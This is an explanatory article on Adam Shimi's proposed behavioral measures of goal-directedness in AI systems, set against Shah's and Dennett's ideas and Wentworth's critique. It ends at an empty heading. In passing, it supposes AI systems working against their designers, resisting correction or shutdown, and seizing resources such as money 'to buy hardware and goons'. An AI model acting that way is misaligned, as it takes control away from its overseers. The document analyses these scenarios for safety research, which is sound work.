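# Adam Shimi's Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness

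## Shah's question about goals and Dennett's answer

In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, Adam Shimi (2021) proposed studying whether a system pursues goals by reducing everything it would do in every situation to a few numbers. He called these numbers "sufficient", a statistical term for a summary that keeps everything relevant to a given question. John Wentworth, another contributor to the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers discuss their work, replied that Shimi had given no argument for sufficiency and that the numbers were only proxies, measures that usually track a concept but can fail to. Shimi eventually agreed with him.

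Shimi was studying goal-directedness, the degree to which a system acts to bring about some goal. People who worry about advanced AI often talk about goals, usually about machines that have the wrong ones. They paid much less attention to what it takes for a machine to have a goal at all until 2018, when Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, raised the question in a series of forum posts.

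The discussion borrows its vocabulary from decision theory and machine learning. A *policy* is a rule that determines a system's action from what it has observed so far. In an example from the textbook section *9.3 Sequential Decisions*, the policy is to take the umbrella if the forecast is cloudy and leave it at home otherwise. A *reward* is a number that a designer assigns to each step of the system's activity, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase the total reward. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, which may be states of the world or entire histories, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A policy's *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of all the histories it could lead to, each multiplied by its probability. An *expected utility maximizer* is a system whose policy has the highest possible expected utility.

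### Two players of one game

Shah began *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with what he called the misspecified goal argument. A very intelligent system can make long-term plans to achieve its goal. If its designers have specified that goal even slightly wrong, the plans will conflict with what the designers want, and the system will work against them. The argument gives no reason to expect a system without a goal to make long-term plans against anybody, though such a system could still fail in other ways, as a self-driving car does when it mistakes a pedestrian for part of the road. So it matters whether a capable system must have a goal, and answering that question requires a way to tell which systems have one.

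Suppose two programs play TicTacToe. One reads the rules and the position and runs a minimax search, which works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best result against an opponent who always makes the most damaging reply. The other looks up its move in a huge table that lists the minimax choice for every position. The two programs play the same moves, but most people feel that the first is trying to win and the second isn't.

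According to Shah, the two programs differ in how they respond when the game changes. If the winning condition is reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the search program adopts the new rule and still plays well, while the table program keeps making its old moves and is easy to beat. Shah tentatively concluded that a system is goal-directed if there is some goal such that one can predict the system's behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

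The example shows less about the programs' internals than it may seem to. A bigger table that also had entries for the reversed game would do as well as the search program after the rules changed. By Shah's criterion, it would then count as directed at winning, at least for those two games. The criterion concerns behavior over a range of circumstances but does not specify how wide that range must be.

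It also needs some limit on what may count as a goal. Otherwise, one could credit the table program with the goal of playing the moves in its table, and that goal predicts its play under any rules. Shah wanted to exclude such goals, along with "pick actions that start with the letter A", and allow goals like human well-being. He admitted he did not know how to draw the line in theory.

### Every policy maximizes something

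Many people thought they could skip this difficulty because a family of results called coherence arguments seemed to show that any sufficiently intelligent system has goals. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange. After three trades he can end up with the drink he started with and three pennies less. More generally, if someone departs from expected utility maximization, some other strategy never does worse than his and is sometimes certain to do better. The best known theorem in the family, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), concerns preferences among gambles. If a person's preferences obey a few axioms, some utility function represents them, and the person always chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility. A superintelligent machine would presumably have repaired any lapse that a human could spot,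 so it would look to us like an expected utility maximizer, and such maximizers have a reputation for being dangerous.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepted that we should expect such a machine to look coherent and denied that anything follows about goals. Take any policy at all, and suppose we know what it does after every possible history. Write *h* for the history so far and *a* for an action, and define:

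U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can get, and a policy that departs from it gets 0 wherever it does so. The given policy therefore maximizes U, whatever that policy is. A cruder variant gives utility 1 to the whole history that actually occurs and 0 to all others. With either utility function, a robot that only twitches counts as a perfect maximizer of the utility of twitching in exactly that way.

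The step-by-step version needs a small change when actions affect how long the activity lasts. For example, a policy might switch the machine off at the first step but prescribe further work if the machine is still on after that. This policy gets a total utility of 1. Another policy that leaves the machine on at the first step and then follows the first policy loses one point but may gain many. Setting utility to 0 forever after the first departure from the policy fixes this. The original version works unchanged when the activity never ends.

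Shah argued that his construction does not strip the VNM theorem of all content, because the theorem's axioms mostly concern lotteries and the construction contains none. Each action in it leads to one known next state. In such a deterministic world the axioms require only transitive preferences (anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C), and an observer can always supply these by ranking the history the machine chose above the ones it passed up. Shah was disputing only the inference from intelligence alone to goal-directedness here, not the separate claim that humans are likely to build goal-directed machines.

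Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics but disputed its importance. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that there is a pressure toward goals, a weaker claim than the proof others had seen. Shah replied that the reasoning works if one assumes that the system cares about things, and that those things are probably simple, but that this already assumes goal-directedness. The same reply applies to the observation that training on results weeds out machines that run in circles. Training does weed them out, but the goal comes from how the results are graded, not from the theorem.

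In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, any policy is optimal for some rewards if one can choose the rewards at every step freely. A large enough reward for whatever the policy does at each step outweighs everything later. If one instead sets the intermediate rewards to zero and values only the final state, coherence becomes a real constraint, which a policy can fail to meet. The triviality in the first case comes from the freedom to pick the utility function after seeing the behavior.

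### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett faced the same problem decades earlier when he asked what it is to have beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) answered that having them is a matter of how well a certain strategy predicts behavior. The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*, and he regards it as the "flagship expression" of his position, according to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary for AI safety readers.

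There are several ways to predict what a thing will do. Taking the *physical stance* means working out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the *design stance* means ignoring the materials and assuming that the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, the design stance fails and one has to return to the physical stance.

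Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats an object as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, they might predict that a chess computer won't take its opponent's knight because it knows it would lose its rook and doesn't want to. Dennett observes that even when this reasoning doesn't single out one move, it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

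Dennett applies the stance to thermostats too. The thermostat turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants". He thinks this is more than a figure of speech, because all there is to being a believer is being a system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. A thermostat is the simplest case, with half a dozen beliefs at most. Even those are hardly about heat, since the same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose the thermostat could also see shivering occupants, knew some geography, and could buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, there would be fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, and it would change its own state to suit changes in its surroundings. Dennett sees no point at which a mere mechanism suddenly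 becomes a true believer. He thinks the differences are of degree, though enormous between a thermostat and a person.

A definition this broad might exclude nothing, an objection Dennett raises himself using the lectern he is speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance gave us no new predictive power.

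### What "better" has to mean

Shah's utility function fails as an explanation for the same reason as the lectern's desire. Writing down U requires the whole policy, and finding what maximizes U only recovers that policy, so the explanation is as long as the behavior it explains. By contrast, "It is trying to win" explains the minimax program's moves in thousands of positions in a few words, and it still holds after the change of rules. Suppose, then, that a goal explanation counts only if it is better than its rivals. Every policy still maximizes some utility function, but that is no longer enough to give the twitching robot a goal, because "it twitches" explains the same behavior more simply.

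Ronny Fernandez made this reply to Shah directly in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He called the argument technically sound and proposed that a system's behavior is goal-directed when modeling it as a utility maximizer predicts it more efficiently than other descriptions do. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a somewhat different standard, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Its wanting food explains exactly those behaviors, and no single chemical explanation does. A single mechanism explains everything a simple thermostat does, so saying that it wants something doesn't unify its behavior.

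These standards agree on the easy cases, but neither defines a measure. "Better" cannot simply mean more accurate. Dennett imagines Martians who predict every human movement from the motions of particles, with accuracy nobody could beat. He insists that they would still miss something, because indefinitely many different finger movements would place the same order for 500 shares of General Motors with the same effect on the market, and only someone who sees the order as an order can see what these movements have in common. If "better" meant more convenient for the observer, the thermostat would have beliefs for the householder but none for the engineer, and Dennett wants the success of the stance to be an objective fact.

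Dennett's answer still depends on a tradeoff between accuracy and economy, and he never says how many wrong predictions an explanation may make in return for being short. Economy could mean either a short description or one that takes little computation to use, and these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations differently. Dennett also allows that two rival interpretations may be about equally good, with no further fact to decide between them. And he takes goals to be desires in the everyday sense, which is enough for predicting what one's neighbors will do but a rather weak basis for mathematics.

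### Five tests from the literature

In January 2021, shortly before his own proposal, Shimi published a literature review with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman. They drew five tests for any definition of goal-directedness from writings in AI safety, philosophy and psychology. They were reporting other people's intuitions and did not vouch for all of them.

The test of restricted goals comes straight from Shah: the set of all utility functions is too large to serve as the set of goals, so a definition must use a narrower class or something else altogether, such as goals stated in the system's own concepts. Explainability comes from Dennett. A definition should bring with it a way of explaining systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed the system, the further that explanation should outdo mechanical ones, both in precision and in economy. (Shah, commenting on a draft, doubted that this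 would tell us much about AI risk.)

Under the generalization test, a more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes. The TicTacToe case supports this test, as does half a century of psychology research contrasting habits, which are automatic and take little effort but are inflexible, with deliberate behavior, which takes more effort but still works when circumstances change. Under the far-sightedness test, a more goal-directed system should have goals with a longer timescale. This test appears almost only in writing on AI safety, where the feared scenarios require long plans. A system with only short-term goals could still meet Dennett's criteria. Shimi left far-sightedness out when he turned the tests into numbers.

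The remaining test concerns competence, which the three authors split in two. *Ideal accomplishment* is how far a system can get toward its goal. In chess, this means whether it can win, and against what range of opponents. *Efficiency* is how fast it gets there. They require only enough ideal accomplishment for the goal to show in the system's behavior. A poor chess player wants to win as much as a good one does, and from the intentional stance the two differ in their beliefs about the game. Efficiency, however, should rise with goal-directedness, since a rational agent takes no needless detours. A possible counterexample from the review is the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that picks at random from the top few percent of actions instead of always taking the best one. Taylor hoped that such a system would still reach its goal in many cases while avoiding the side effects of all-out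 optimization. If she is right, a system can lose a good deal of efficiency and still pursue the same goal.

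## Shimi's proposal: four numbers for each goal and one for the system

Shimi divides the study of goal-directedness into two steps. The first is to define it in terms of a system's complete behavior, meaning everything the system would do from every starting state of every environment under consideration. This step may assume unlimited computing power and even ask questions that no computer could answer. The second is to find ways to estimate goal-directedness from the internals of real systems, since nobody ever has the complete behavior of an interesting one. Internals such as source code and trained weights matter only in this second step. If Shah's two TicTacToe programs would play alike under every possible change of rules, Shimi would therefore call them equally goal-directed, although one searches and the other uses a table.

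His reason is that the dangers people associate with goals, such as a machine resisting correction, are dangers of behavior. In a later restatement, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he argued that people who talk about goal-directedness care about a range of possible behaviors, but said he could not yet tell whether a given behavior belonged in that range. Until someone can, a researcher who searches inside a neural network for its goals doesn't know what to look for. Shimi counted searching this way among his own mistakes.

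Shimi wanted a summary of a system's behavior because the complete behavior is far too much for anyone to read. He first published his proposal as "A Behavioral Definition of Goal-Directedness", then rewrote the post as *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, leaving most of the formulas unchanged. He explained that the new version offered only numbers that make the behavior legible to humans, not a definition, so it has no formula that combines them into a single degree of goal-directedness. Each possible goal gets four numbers (complexity, generalization, efficiency and explainability), which Shimi together calls the goal's *focus*. A fifth number describes the system without reference to any goal.

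### Corridors, programs and goals

This example uses two corridors, each five cells long. One has a mark on its right end cell and the other on its left. A program placed in a corridor can step left, step right or wait, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. A *seeker* walks straight to the mark. A *dawdler* does the same but waits once before each step. An *always-right* program steps right every time, regardless of where the mark is.

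Shimi's setting is a general version of this. The system is a program that takes in observations one after another and returns actions. Shimi assumes a finite, though possibly enormous, set of environments so that averages over them always exist. Each environment has finitely many states, and every starting state counts equally. The environments are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result, and partially observed, so the program may not receive full information about the current state. (Technically, each is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, without the usual rewards.)

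A goal is a function that maps each environment to the set of states to reach. "The marked cell" and "the rightmost cell" are both goals in this sense, and they pick out the same cell in one corridor but different cells in the other. In Shimi's earlier post *Focus* (June 2020), a goal was a set of states in one fixed environment. Joe Collman suggested the broader definition in a comment on that post, because a system's behavior in several environments can distinguish goals that look the same in one.

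Shimi concedes that this form is limited. It cannot represent partial success, and it fits a thermostat badly, because a thermostat has to keep the room warm, not just warm it once. But it does deal with one of Shah's troublesome cases, "Pick actions that start with the letter A." This is a rule about actions, so it cannot be a goal here unless the environment's states record what the system did.

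Someone could still cheat by naming as the goal whatever states the system ends up in. Shimi prevents this with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or computes a given function. Writing K for this length, g for the goal and π for the system's program, he admits a goal only if K(g) < K(π). A program that works out where π ends up would normally have to simulate π, and so would be longer than π. No general procedure can calculate K, but that doesn't matter at this step of the research.

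The rule works poorly for very small programs. "Always step right" is about as short as a program can be, so hardly any goal is simpler than it, and "the rightmost cell" probably isn't. The corridor example therefore works only if we ignore the rule, or if the program is much longer and the corridors are a small part of its world.

Complexity also determines one of the four numbers, 1 − 1/K(g). This number rises with complexity but is close to 1 for most goals. It is 0.99 when K(g) is 100 and 0.999 when K(g) is 1,000. Shimi wanted it only for comparing goals that do about equally well on the other factors, to judge which of them training would be more likely to produce.

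### How often and how fast

Shimi calculates the generalization factor from the starting states where the goal is reachable. In each environment, he takes the share of these states from which the program reaches the goal and subtracts a correction for easy goals. He then averages over the environments and replaces any negative result with 0.

Excluding the two starts where the program already stands on the mark leaves eight, four in each corridor. The seeker reaches the mark from all eight and the always-right program from four, so before the correction they score 1 and 1/2. These scores depend heavily on which environments are in the set. With nine corridors marked on the right and one on the left, the always-right program would score 0.9. Shah had looked for goals in how a system copes with new circumstances. Shimi's factor expresses this as a number, but someone still has to choose which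 circumstances to include.

Shimi includes the correction because every program reaches the goal "any state at all". In 2020 he considered giving less weight to goals that contain more states, but the number of states can mislead, since even a single state is easy to reach if everything leads there. The 2021 version instead uses a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random. The *triviality* of a goal is 1 divided by the number of steps needed for this policy's probability of being in a goal state to exceed a set threshold. For "any state at all", the random policy exceeds the threshold at the first step, so the triviality is 1 and the generalization factor drops to 0.

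Shimi did not know how to choose the percentage, which he called mix_thresh, and asked his readers for suggestions. The choice can determine whether the seeker's success counts. A random walker who starts next to the mark, and may wander off it again, never has more than a 1/3 chance of being on it. With a threshold of 50 percent, that chance never passes the threshold, so the triviality is 0 and the seeker keeps its full score. With a threshold of 10 percent, it passes on the first step, so the triviality for that start is 1, which would cancel the seeker's success. If the walk instead ends when the walker reaches the mark, the chance of having reached it passes 50 percent after three steps, which gives a triviality of 1/3. Shimi also left open how to combine different starting states into one triviality for the environment.

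Efficiency measures only the starts from which the program succeeds. For each of these, Shimi divides the number of steps an optimal policy would take by the number the program takes, then averages within each environment and across environments. The seeker scores 1. The dawdler reaches the mark as reliably as the seeker but scores 1/2, because it needs two actions for every cell it crosses. The always-right program also scores 1 for the goal "the marked cell", because the average excludes its four failures.

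The optimal policy in this comparison is the single policy with the highest expected total reward across the whole set of environments. The reward is −1 for each step off the goal and 0 on the goal, where the episode ends. If several policies tie, Shimi uses the one that gives the program the highest efficiency.

This causes a problem when the programs can't observe everything about their environment. Suppose they can see which cell they are in but notice the mark only when they step on it. From the second cell from the left, the best plan is to check the left end first, which takes 1 step if the mark is there and 5 if it isn't. Going right first takes 3 steps if the mark is at the right end and 7 if it isn't. In the right-marked corridor, the always-right program takes 3 steps and the optimal policy takes 5, a ratio of 5/3. The program's failure in the left-marked corridor isn't counted,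 and its average is above 1, although Shimi intended all four factors to lie between 0 and 1.

### How well the goal explains the moves

Suppose AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays only against its stronger successor AlphaZero. It will lose consistently, but Shimi, who used this example in *Focus*, thought it would still be trying to win. There he measured how far a system's actions are from those of policies that reinforcement learning could produce for the goal, including half-trained ones. A bad player could therefore count as fully directed at winning if its actions were close to those of a half-trained policy.

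Shimi needed to exclude policies with hardly any training. If training can start from any policy and stop immediately, every policy counts as a product of training, and so as perfectly directed at every goal. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the policy's estimates for every state at least once. Shah objected that such a policy would know too much. Someone who wants sweet things may try an unfamiliar fruit and find it bitter, while a policy that had already visited every state would avoid the fruit. The person would then look less goal-directed just because they didn't know the fruit was bitter.

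The explainability factor also compares the system with trained policies, but it sets a condition on their results instead of their training. The trained policy, μ, must do n times better than acting at random. Shimi admits he has no idea what n should be. If n is small, nearly aimless policies qualify, and there are so many of them that one is likely to resemble the system by accident. If n is large, only strong policies qualify, and a weak system won't resemble any of them.

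To compare the system with μ, Shimi uses the *action-value function* of μ, which gives the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given state and following μ from then on. For a seeker three steps from the mark, with a reward of −1 for every step off it, stepping toward the mark has a value of −3, waiting −4 and stepping away −5, so waiting is a smaller error than stepping away. At each step, Shimi takes the difference between the best available value and the value of the action the system chose, and divides it by the best value. He averages this along the system's path, then over starting states and environments, and uses whichever μ gives the highest result. If a path never reaches the goal, he cuts it off after an arbitrary time.

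The printed formula doesn't quite match Shimi's description. In the example, stepping away from the mark gives (−3 + 5)/(−3), or −2/3, and no mistake can give a positive number. If the rewards keep the values positive, the fraction measures error, but a perfect match is then 0, so one has to subtract the result from 1 before looking for the highest. Shimi's discussion makes clear that he wanted 1 to mean that the goal explains the system perfectly. On that reading, the seeker scores 1 for "the marked cell".

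This is Shimi's version of the intentional stance, with a trained policy in place of Dennett's rational agent. But Dennett predicts from beliefs and desires together, and beliefs do not appear explicitly in Shimi's numbers. If a system acts sensibly on a false belief, its moves score badly. A poorly trained μ may make some of the same mistakes, but then we can't tell from the numbers whether the system lacks knowledge or skill.

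AlphaGo may score well on explainability even when it loses. But in a set of environments that contains only games against AlphaZero, it never reaches a winning state, so its generalization factor is 0. The generalization factor keeps rising with success well past the minimum that Shimi and his coauthors asked for in the *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*.

### What a short program explains

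The always-right program reaches the goal "the rightmost cell" from every start, takes the shortest route, and makes the same moves as a policy trained for that goal would. It therefore scores perfectly on generalization (before the correction), efficiency and explainability, even though the rule "step right" explains all of this behavior without any goal.

Shimi's fifth number is meant to catch such cases. It is the highest score that any sufficiently short program gets at predicting the system's actions. A program's score is the proportion of actions it predicts correctly along the system's own path, again averaged over starts and environments. He got the idea from Dennett's design stance, which the literature review equates with a "gears-level model", the forum's term for an account of how a thing's parts make it work. However, the formula allows any sufficiently short program, whether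 or not it describes the system's parts.

Subtracting this baseline from a goal's explainability gives a number between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the goal explains the system better, a value near −1 means the short program does, and a value near 0 means they do equally well or equally badly. For the always-right program and "the rightmost cell", both scores are 1, so the difference is 0. For the seeker and "the marked cell", a rule such as "always step right" predicts every move in one corridor and none in the other, so the difference is 1/2.

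That result depends on which short programs are allowed. "Step toward the mark" is also short, and it predicts the seeker perfectly. If it is allowed, the seeker's difference is also 0, and a goal is no more necessary to explain the seeker than to explain the always-right program. Shimi limits the length of the predicting program to some C, which he assumes is much smaller than K(π), but he gives no value for C. A limit far below the seeker's length would exclude "step toward the mark". It would also exclude "always step right" when the system is the always-right program, so the literal rule tests neither toy program fairly. In a large system, C determines how elaborate a mechanism may be before a goal becomes the better explanation, which is much the same question that Dennett left open.

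The subtraction has another weakness, which Shimi partly noticed. The goal's score gives partial credit for near misses, while the short program's prediction is either right or wrong. If the actions are angles in steps of 5 degrees, a short program that is always off by one step scores 0. Shimi proposed using a measure of similarity between actions in such cases. Without one, the comparison favors the goal. The goal's score can also draw on all the results of training, with no limit on the size of μ.

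### One goal among many, and a world with chance

Every admissible goal has its own focus, so the full summary of a system is a very long list. A reader may want to know whether a single goal stands out, for instance because a system fixed on a narrow aim seems more dangerous. Shimi tentatively suggests comparing goals by their generalization, since a goal with more of it "points more often in the right direction". If one goal has about twice the generalization of the next highest, he would call it the system's representative goal. Otherwise the system has no clear representative goal. He didn't know how to interpret a system with two goals far ahead of the rest.

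Given a choice between "the marked cell" and "the rightmost cell", the rule correctly assigns the seeker "the marked cell", because the seeker reaches the mark from every start but reaches the rightmost cell from only half of the starts outside it. However, the rule also assigns the always-right program "the rightmost cell" by the same margin, because the rule doesn't account for the baseline.

Looser versions of a goal are also a problem. Collman objected in 2020 that a system focused on fetching him bananas should not count as maximally focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi replied that, by his measure at the time, adding states to a goal could never lower a system's focus on it, so he needed to weigh goals by their triviality. In the corridors, the seeker also always reaches "the marked cell or the one beside it". For "the marked cell" to lead by a factor of two, the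 correction would have to at least halve the score of every such looser goal, and whether it does depends on the unsettled threshold.

Shimi thought his proposal could be extended straightforwardly to a world with chance, where the program may choose its actions at random, the environments may respond at random, and some starting states may be more likely than others. Complexity stays the same. For generalization, the probability of eventually reaching the goal replaces a yes or no. Efficiency uses expected times, but a program with any chance of never reaching the goal has an infinite expected time unless only successful runs are counted, and Shimi doesn't say whether to do that. For explainability, he suggested comparing action probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. He noted that it can be infinite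 when one of the distributions gives an action zero probability.

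## Objections to the proposal and Shimi's replies

Shimi left several choices open in his formulas, such as the threshold for triviality and the length limit on short programs. Wentworth objected to the word "sufficient", so his objection would have applied even if Shimi had settled all of these choices.

### What sufficiency would require

Suppose someone draws numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) without knowing its mean or its variance, a measure of its spread. Each number provides information about the mean and variance, and so about future draws. But once they know how many numbers they have, the average of the numbers and the average of their squares, the individual numbers add no further information. The two averages together are therefore called a sufficient statistic. For example, the samples 1, 5, 6 and 2, 3, 7 both sum to 12, and their squares both sum to 62, so they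 support the same conclusions about the curve.

They are sufficient only because the curve is normal. If every number between 0 and some unknown limit were equally likely, the second sample would rule out a limit of 6.5 but the first wouldn't, even though the two samples have the same average. A summary is sufficient for a particular question under particular assumptions, and someone has to show that it is.

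In a comment on *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, Wentworth wrote that Shimi hadn't tried to show that nothing else about a system could matter to someone who already knew its numbers for generalization, efficiency and explainability. Arguing that all three matter was not enough. The stronger claim is hard to show because, for any one goal, the generalization factor is an average, so a system that fails only in unfamiliar environments can score the same as one whose failures have no pattern. Shah's criterion was about this difference. The two systems might have different numbers for other goals, but Shimi gave no reason to think they always would.

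### One goal with many scores

Wentworth also thought the formulas themselves were arbitrary. He asked why Shimi used maximums and averages and not, say, weighted averages or logarithms. His main example was the error at each step in the explainability factor:

(value of the best action − value of the action taken) / value of the best action.

Adding the same constant to all of the trained policy's values doesn't change its preferences, because the best action is still best by the same margin. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change its preferences either. Of the two, only adding a constant changes the error.

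Wentworth gave no numbers, but the corridor example can supply some. Two steps from the mark, a step toward it is worth −2 and a step away is worth −4. If the system steps away, its error depends on the constant:

| Constant added | Best action | Action taken | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 98 | 96 | about 0.02 |

Adding a constant of 2 would make the best value 0 and leave the error undefined. A designer can easily introduce such a constant in practice. Giving 10 points instead of 0 for reaching the mark raises every value by 10, as long as the trained policy always gets there eventually. With 100 points, a step in exactly the wrong direction counts as a 2 percent error, and the goal seems to explain almost anything the system does.

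One could fix this by dividing by the gap between the best and worst actions, which an added constant doesn't change. But dividing by the gap between the best action and the average one would work just as well, and the two fixes give different results. Waiting, worth −3 here, would be an error of 1/2 under the first and 1 under the second. Wentworth's broader point was that if several formulas look equally plausible and aren't equivalent, we don't yet understand the concept well enough to measure it, and whichever formula we pick is a proxy. He compared Shimi's numbers to judging an AI's actions by how often a human presses an approval button. By Goodhart's law, such measures stop tracking what they were meant to track once someone optimizes for them, as anyone could do here by raising the constant to get a high explainability score.

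Shimi granted at once that he had no argument for literal sufficiency. He had meant that the properties seemed, vaguely, to be enough for expressing any question about goals. He still thought the claim was productive, because one could check, for each question, whether the numbers were enough to study it, and look for what was missing if they weren't. Wentworth answered that proxies might sometimes be enough for that, but were definitely not adequate formalizations of the properties. After a private conversation, Shimi wrote in the thread that he agreed. He now thought of the arguments for a definition as a set of equations and the definition as their solution, and he thought it misleading to present one solution as *the* solution if the equations have many.

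### Correlation and secret messages

The same conversation led Wentworth to write *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, which makes the case with an invented story. Engineers at Bell Telephone must ensure that the signals an enemy can see contain no information about a secret message. They measure information by the square of Pearson's correlation coefficient, which seems sensible because it is 0 when there is no information, a value of 1 means that either variable reveals the other completely, and it is the same in both directions. They design a system with zero correlation, but the enemy can still read the messages.

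In one reader's example, the visible signal is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the secret is its square. Their correlation is zero because the negative and positive signals cancel out, yet anyone who sees the signal can work out the secret.

In the story, Claude Shannon then suggests *mutual information*, the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves when someone has to communicate the other. It is zero only when the variables are independent, so a system with zero mutual information does keep the secret. Wentworth explains the difference by noting that many formulas have the three sensible properties of squared correlation. For instance, the properties still hold if one applies an exponential function to both variables before correlating them. Shannon's argument about saved bits leads to only one formula.

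Another reader objected that mutual information can also mislead. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a number so that nobody can feasibly recover it. If someone picks a random number X, hashes both X and X + 1, and then deletes X, the two hashes have high mutual information, but nobody with limited computing power can find or use the connection. This error is on the safe side for the engineers, but it would make them reject encryption that relies on computational difficulty, as real encryption often does. So even a formula that follows uniquely from an argument can miss the intuitive concept if the argument leaves something out, in this case the difficulty of computation.

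A third reader wanted the measure to give partial credit for being nearly right. Learning that a number from 1 to 10 is even gives one bit of information, and so does learning that it is above 5½, but only the second helps much with a decision that depends on the number's size. The right measure therefore depends partly on what it is used for, and Shimi had been reluctant to start from the uses of goal-directedness.

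### Starting again from the applications

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi named his own post as an example of a trap he calls obsessive formalization. ("Deconfusion" is the forum's word for making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about.) A researcher who is uneasy with vague discussion rushes to a formula, then studies it and forgets to check whether it fits the concept. Shimi has a doctorate in theoretical computer science and suspected that people with his background are especially prone to this. He advised philosophers and social scientists, by contrast, to try more mathematics.

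His remedies included building several toy models that contradict each other, and imagining that the formula is wrong and looking for where it fails. He had recently tested a newer formalization of goal-directedness by looking for cases where it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. The explainability factor would have done badly on this test, because with 100 added to the values, the error for walking away from the mark is only 0.02 more than for walking toward it.

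Wentworth recommended working on one application at a time and then unifying the results. He added in a comment that he generally didn't expect a good definition from fewer than three applications, which should differ as much as possible. He compared using several applications to triangulating a point on a map.

Shimi had earlier argued against starting from applications. The arguments about AI risk rest on intuitions about goals, he reasoned, so one might as well study the intuitions directly. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* he wrote "I was wrong" and started again from four uses of the concept:

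- *Convergent subgoals.* Some subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Only systems with high goal-directedness should be able to have them, though not all such systems need to.
- *Replacing optimal policies.* People who reason about AI with goals often assume that it acts optimally, but even AlphaGo doesn't, and optimal behavior can differ a lot from merely competent behavior. Goal-directedness plus some competence should take the place of optimality.
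- *Inner alignment.* Training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, perhaps not the one its designers wanted. Shimi expected some dangerous models to pursue goals without searching in this way. He wanted goal-directedness to be enough for the arguments about such models to apply.
- *Approval-directed systems.* A system that does whatever its overseer would approve of should come out as less goal-directed than a pure maximizer. Shimi shared this intuition but couldn't justify it.

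These requirements constrain a definition more than the earlier intuitions did. The first requires the class of goal-directed systems to be wide enough to include everything that could have convergent subgoals, and the third requires it to be narrow enough that the inner alignment arguments hold for every member. There may be no class that satisfies both. The original numbers fit poorly with the second requirement, because a competent player that always loses, like AlphaGo against AlphaZero, gets a generalization factor of 0. In the post, Shimi lists things to investigate but gives no new formulas.

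### Whether a low score means a safer system

Shah thought explainability was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but he wanted a definition that was informative about AI risk and doubted that this one was. He would choose the definition that made the risk argument work best. A commenter on the literature review went further and suggested looking for any definition that made the standard arguments work, and concluding that the arguments were wrong if there was none.

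Shimi replied that human intuitions are better calibrated for systems that humans can explain by goals, so scenarios involving such systems deserve more credence. If so, we can use explainability to judge how far to trust our forecasts about a system, but not whether the system is dangerous. Shimi accepted that less explainable systems might be dangerous too. As for the suggested search, he thought it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition works. He preferred to formalize what people already mean by goals and then test the arguments against that formalization. He was betting that if the arguments failed that test, they would probably fail in general, but he expected them to succeed.

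Koen Holtman, who had worked on safety interlocks for AI, asked Shimi whether lower numbers were supposed to mean more safety. He saw no connection between the numbers and the danger that a system will turn against its makers. He was also puzzled by Shah's criterion, which counts a system as less goal-directed if its behavior in new circumstances is harder to predict from a goal. He didn't see why such a system would be safer.

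Shimi replied that "safer" has two meanings. A system without goals might still do something unexpected and harmful, but it would be less likely to steal money "to buy hardware and goons" so that nobody could shut it down. He used many numbers instead of one because he thought the pattern across goals could be informative. A system that generalized far better for one goal than for any other seemed to him more at risk of the problems Shah had described.

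This was only a guess, and the corridor example counts against it. The program that always steps right has a clear leading goal, the rightmost cell, yet nobody would worry about it. A low score wouldn't be strong evidence of safety either. Wentworth argued in 2020 that goal-directedness is sufficient to make a misaligned AI dangerous but not necessary, since an AI, like a nuclear weapon, can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop.

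Holtman suggested measuring other properties, including power, short planning horizons, and *indifference*, which is the absence of any incentive to control a particular thing, such as the system's own off switch. He thought that only short planning horizons resembled a lack of goal-directedness. This is also the property connected to far-sightedness, the test that Shimi had left out of his numbers.

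### Behavior and the machinery behind it

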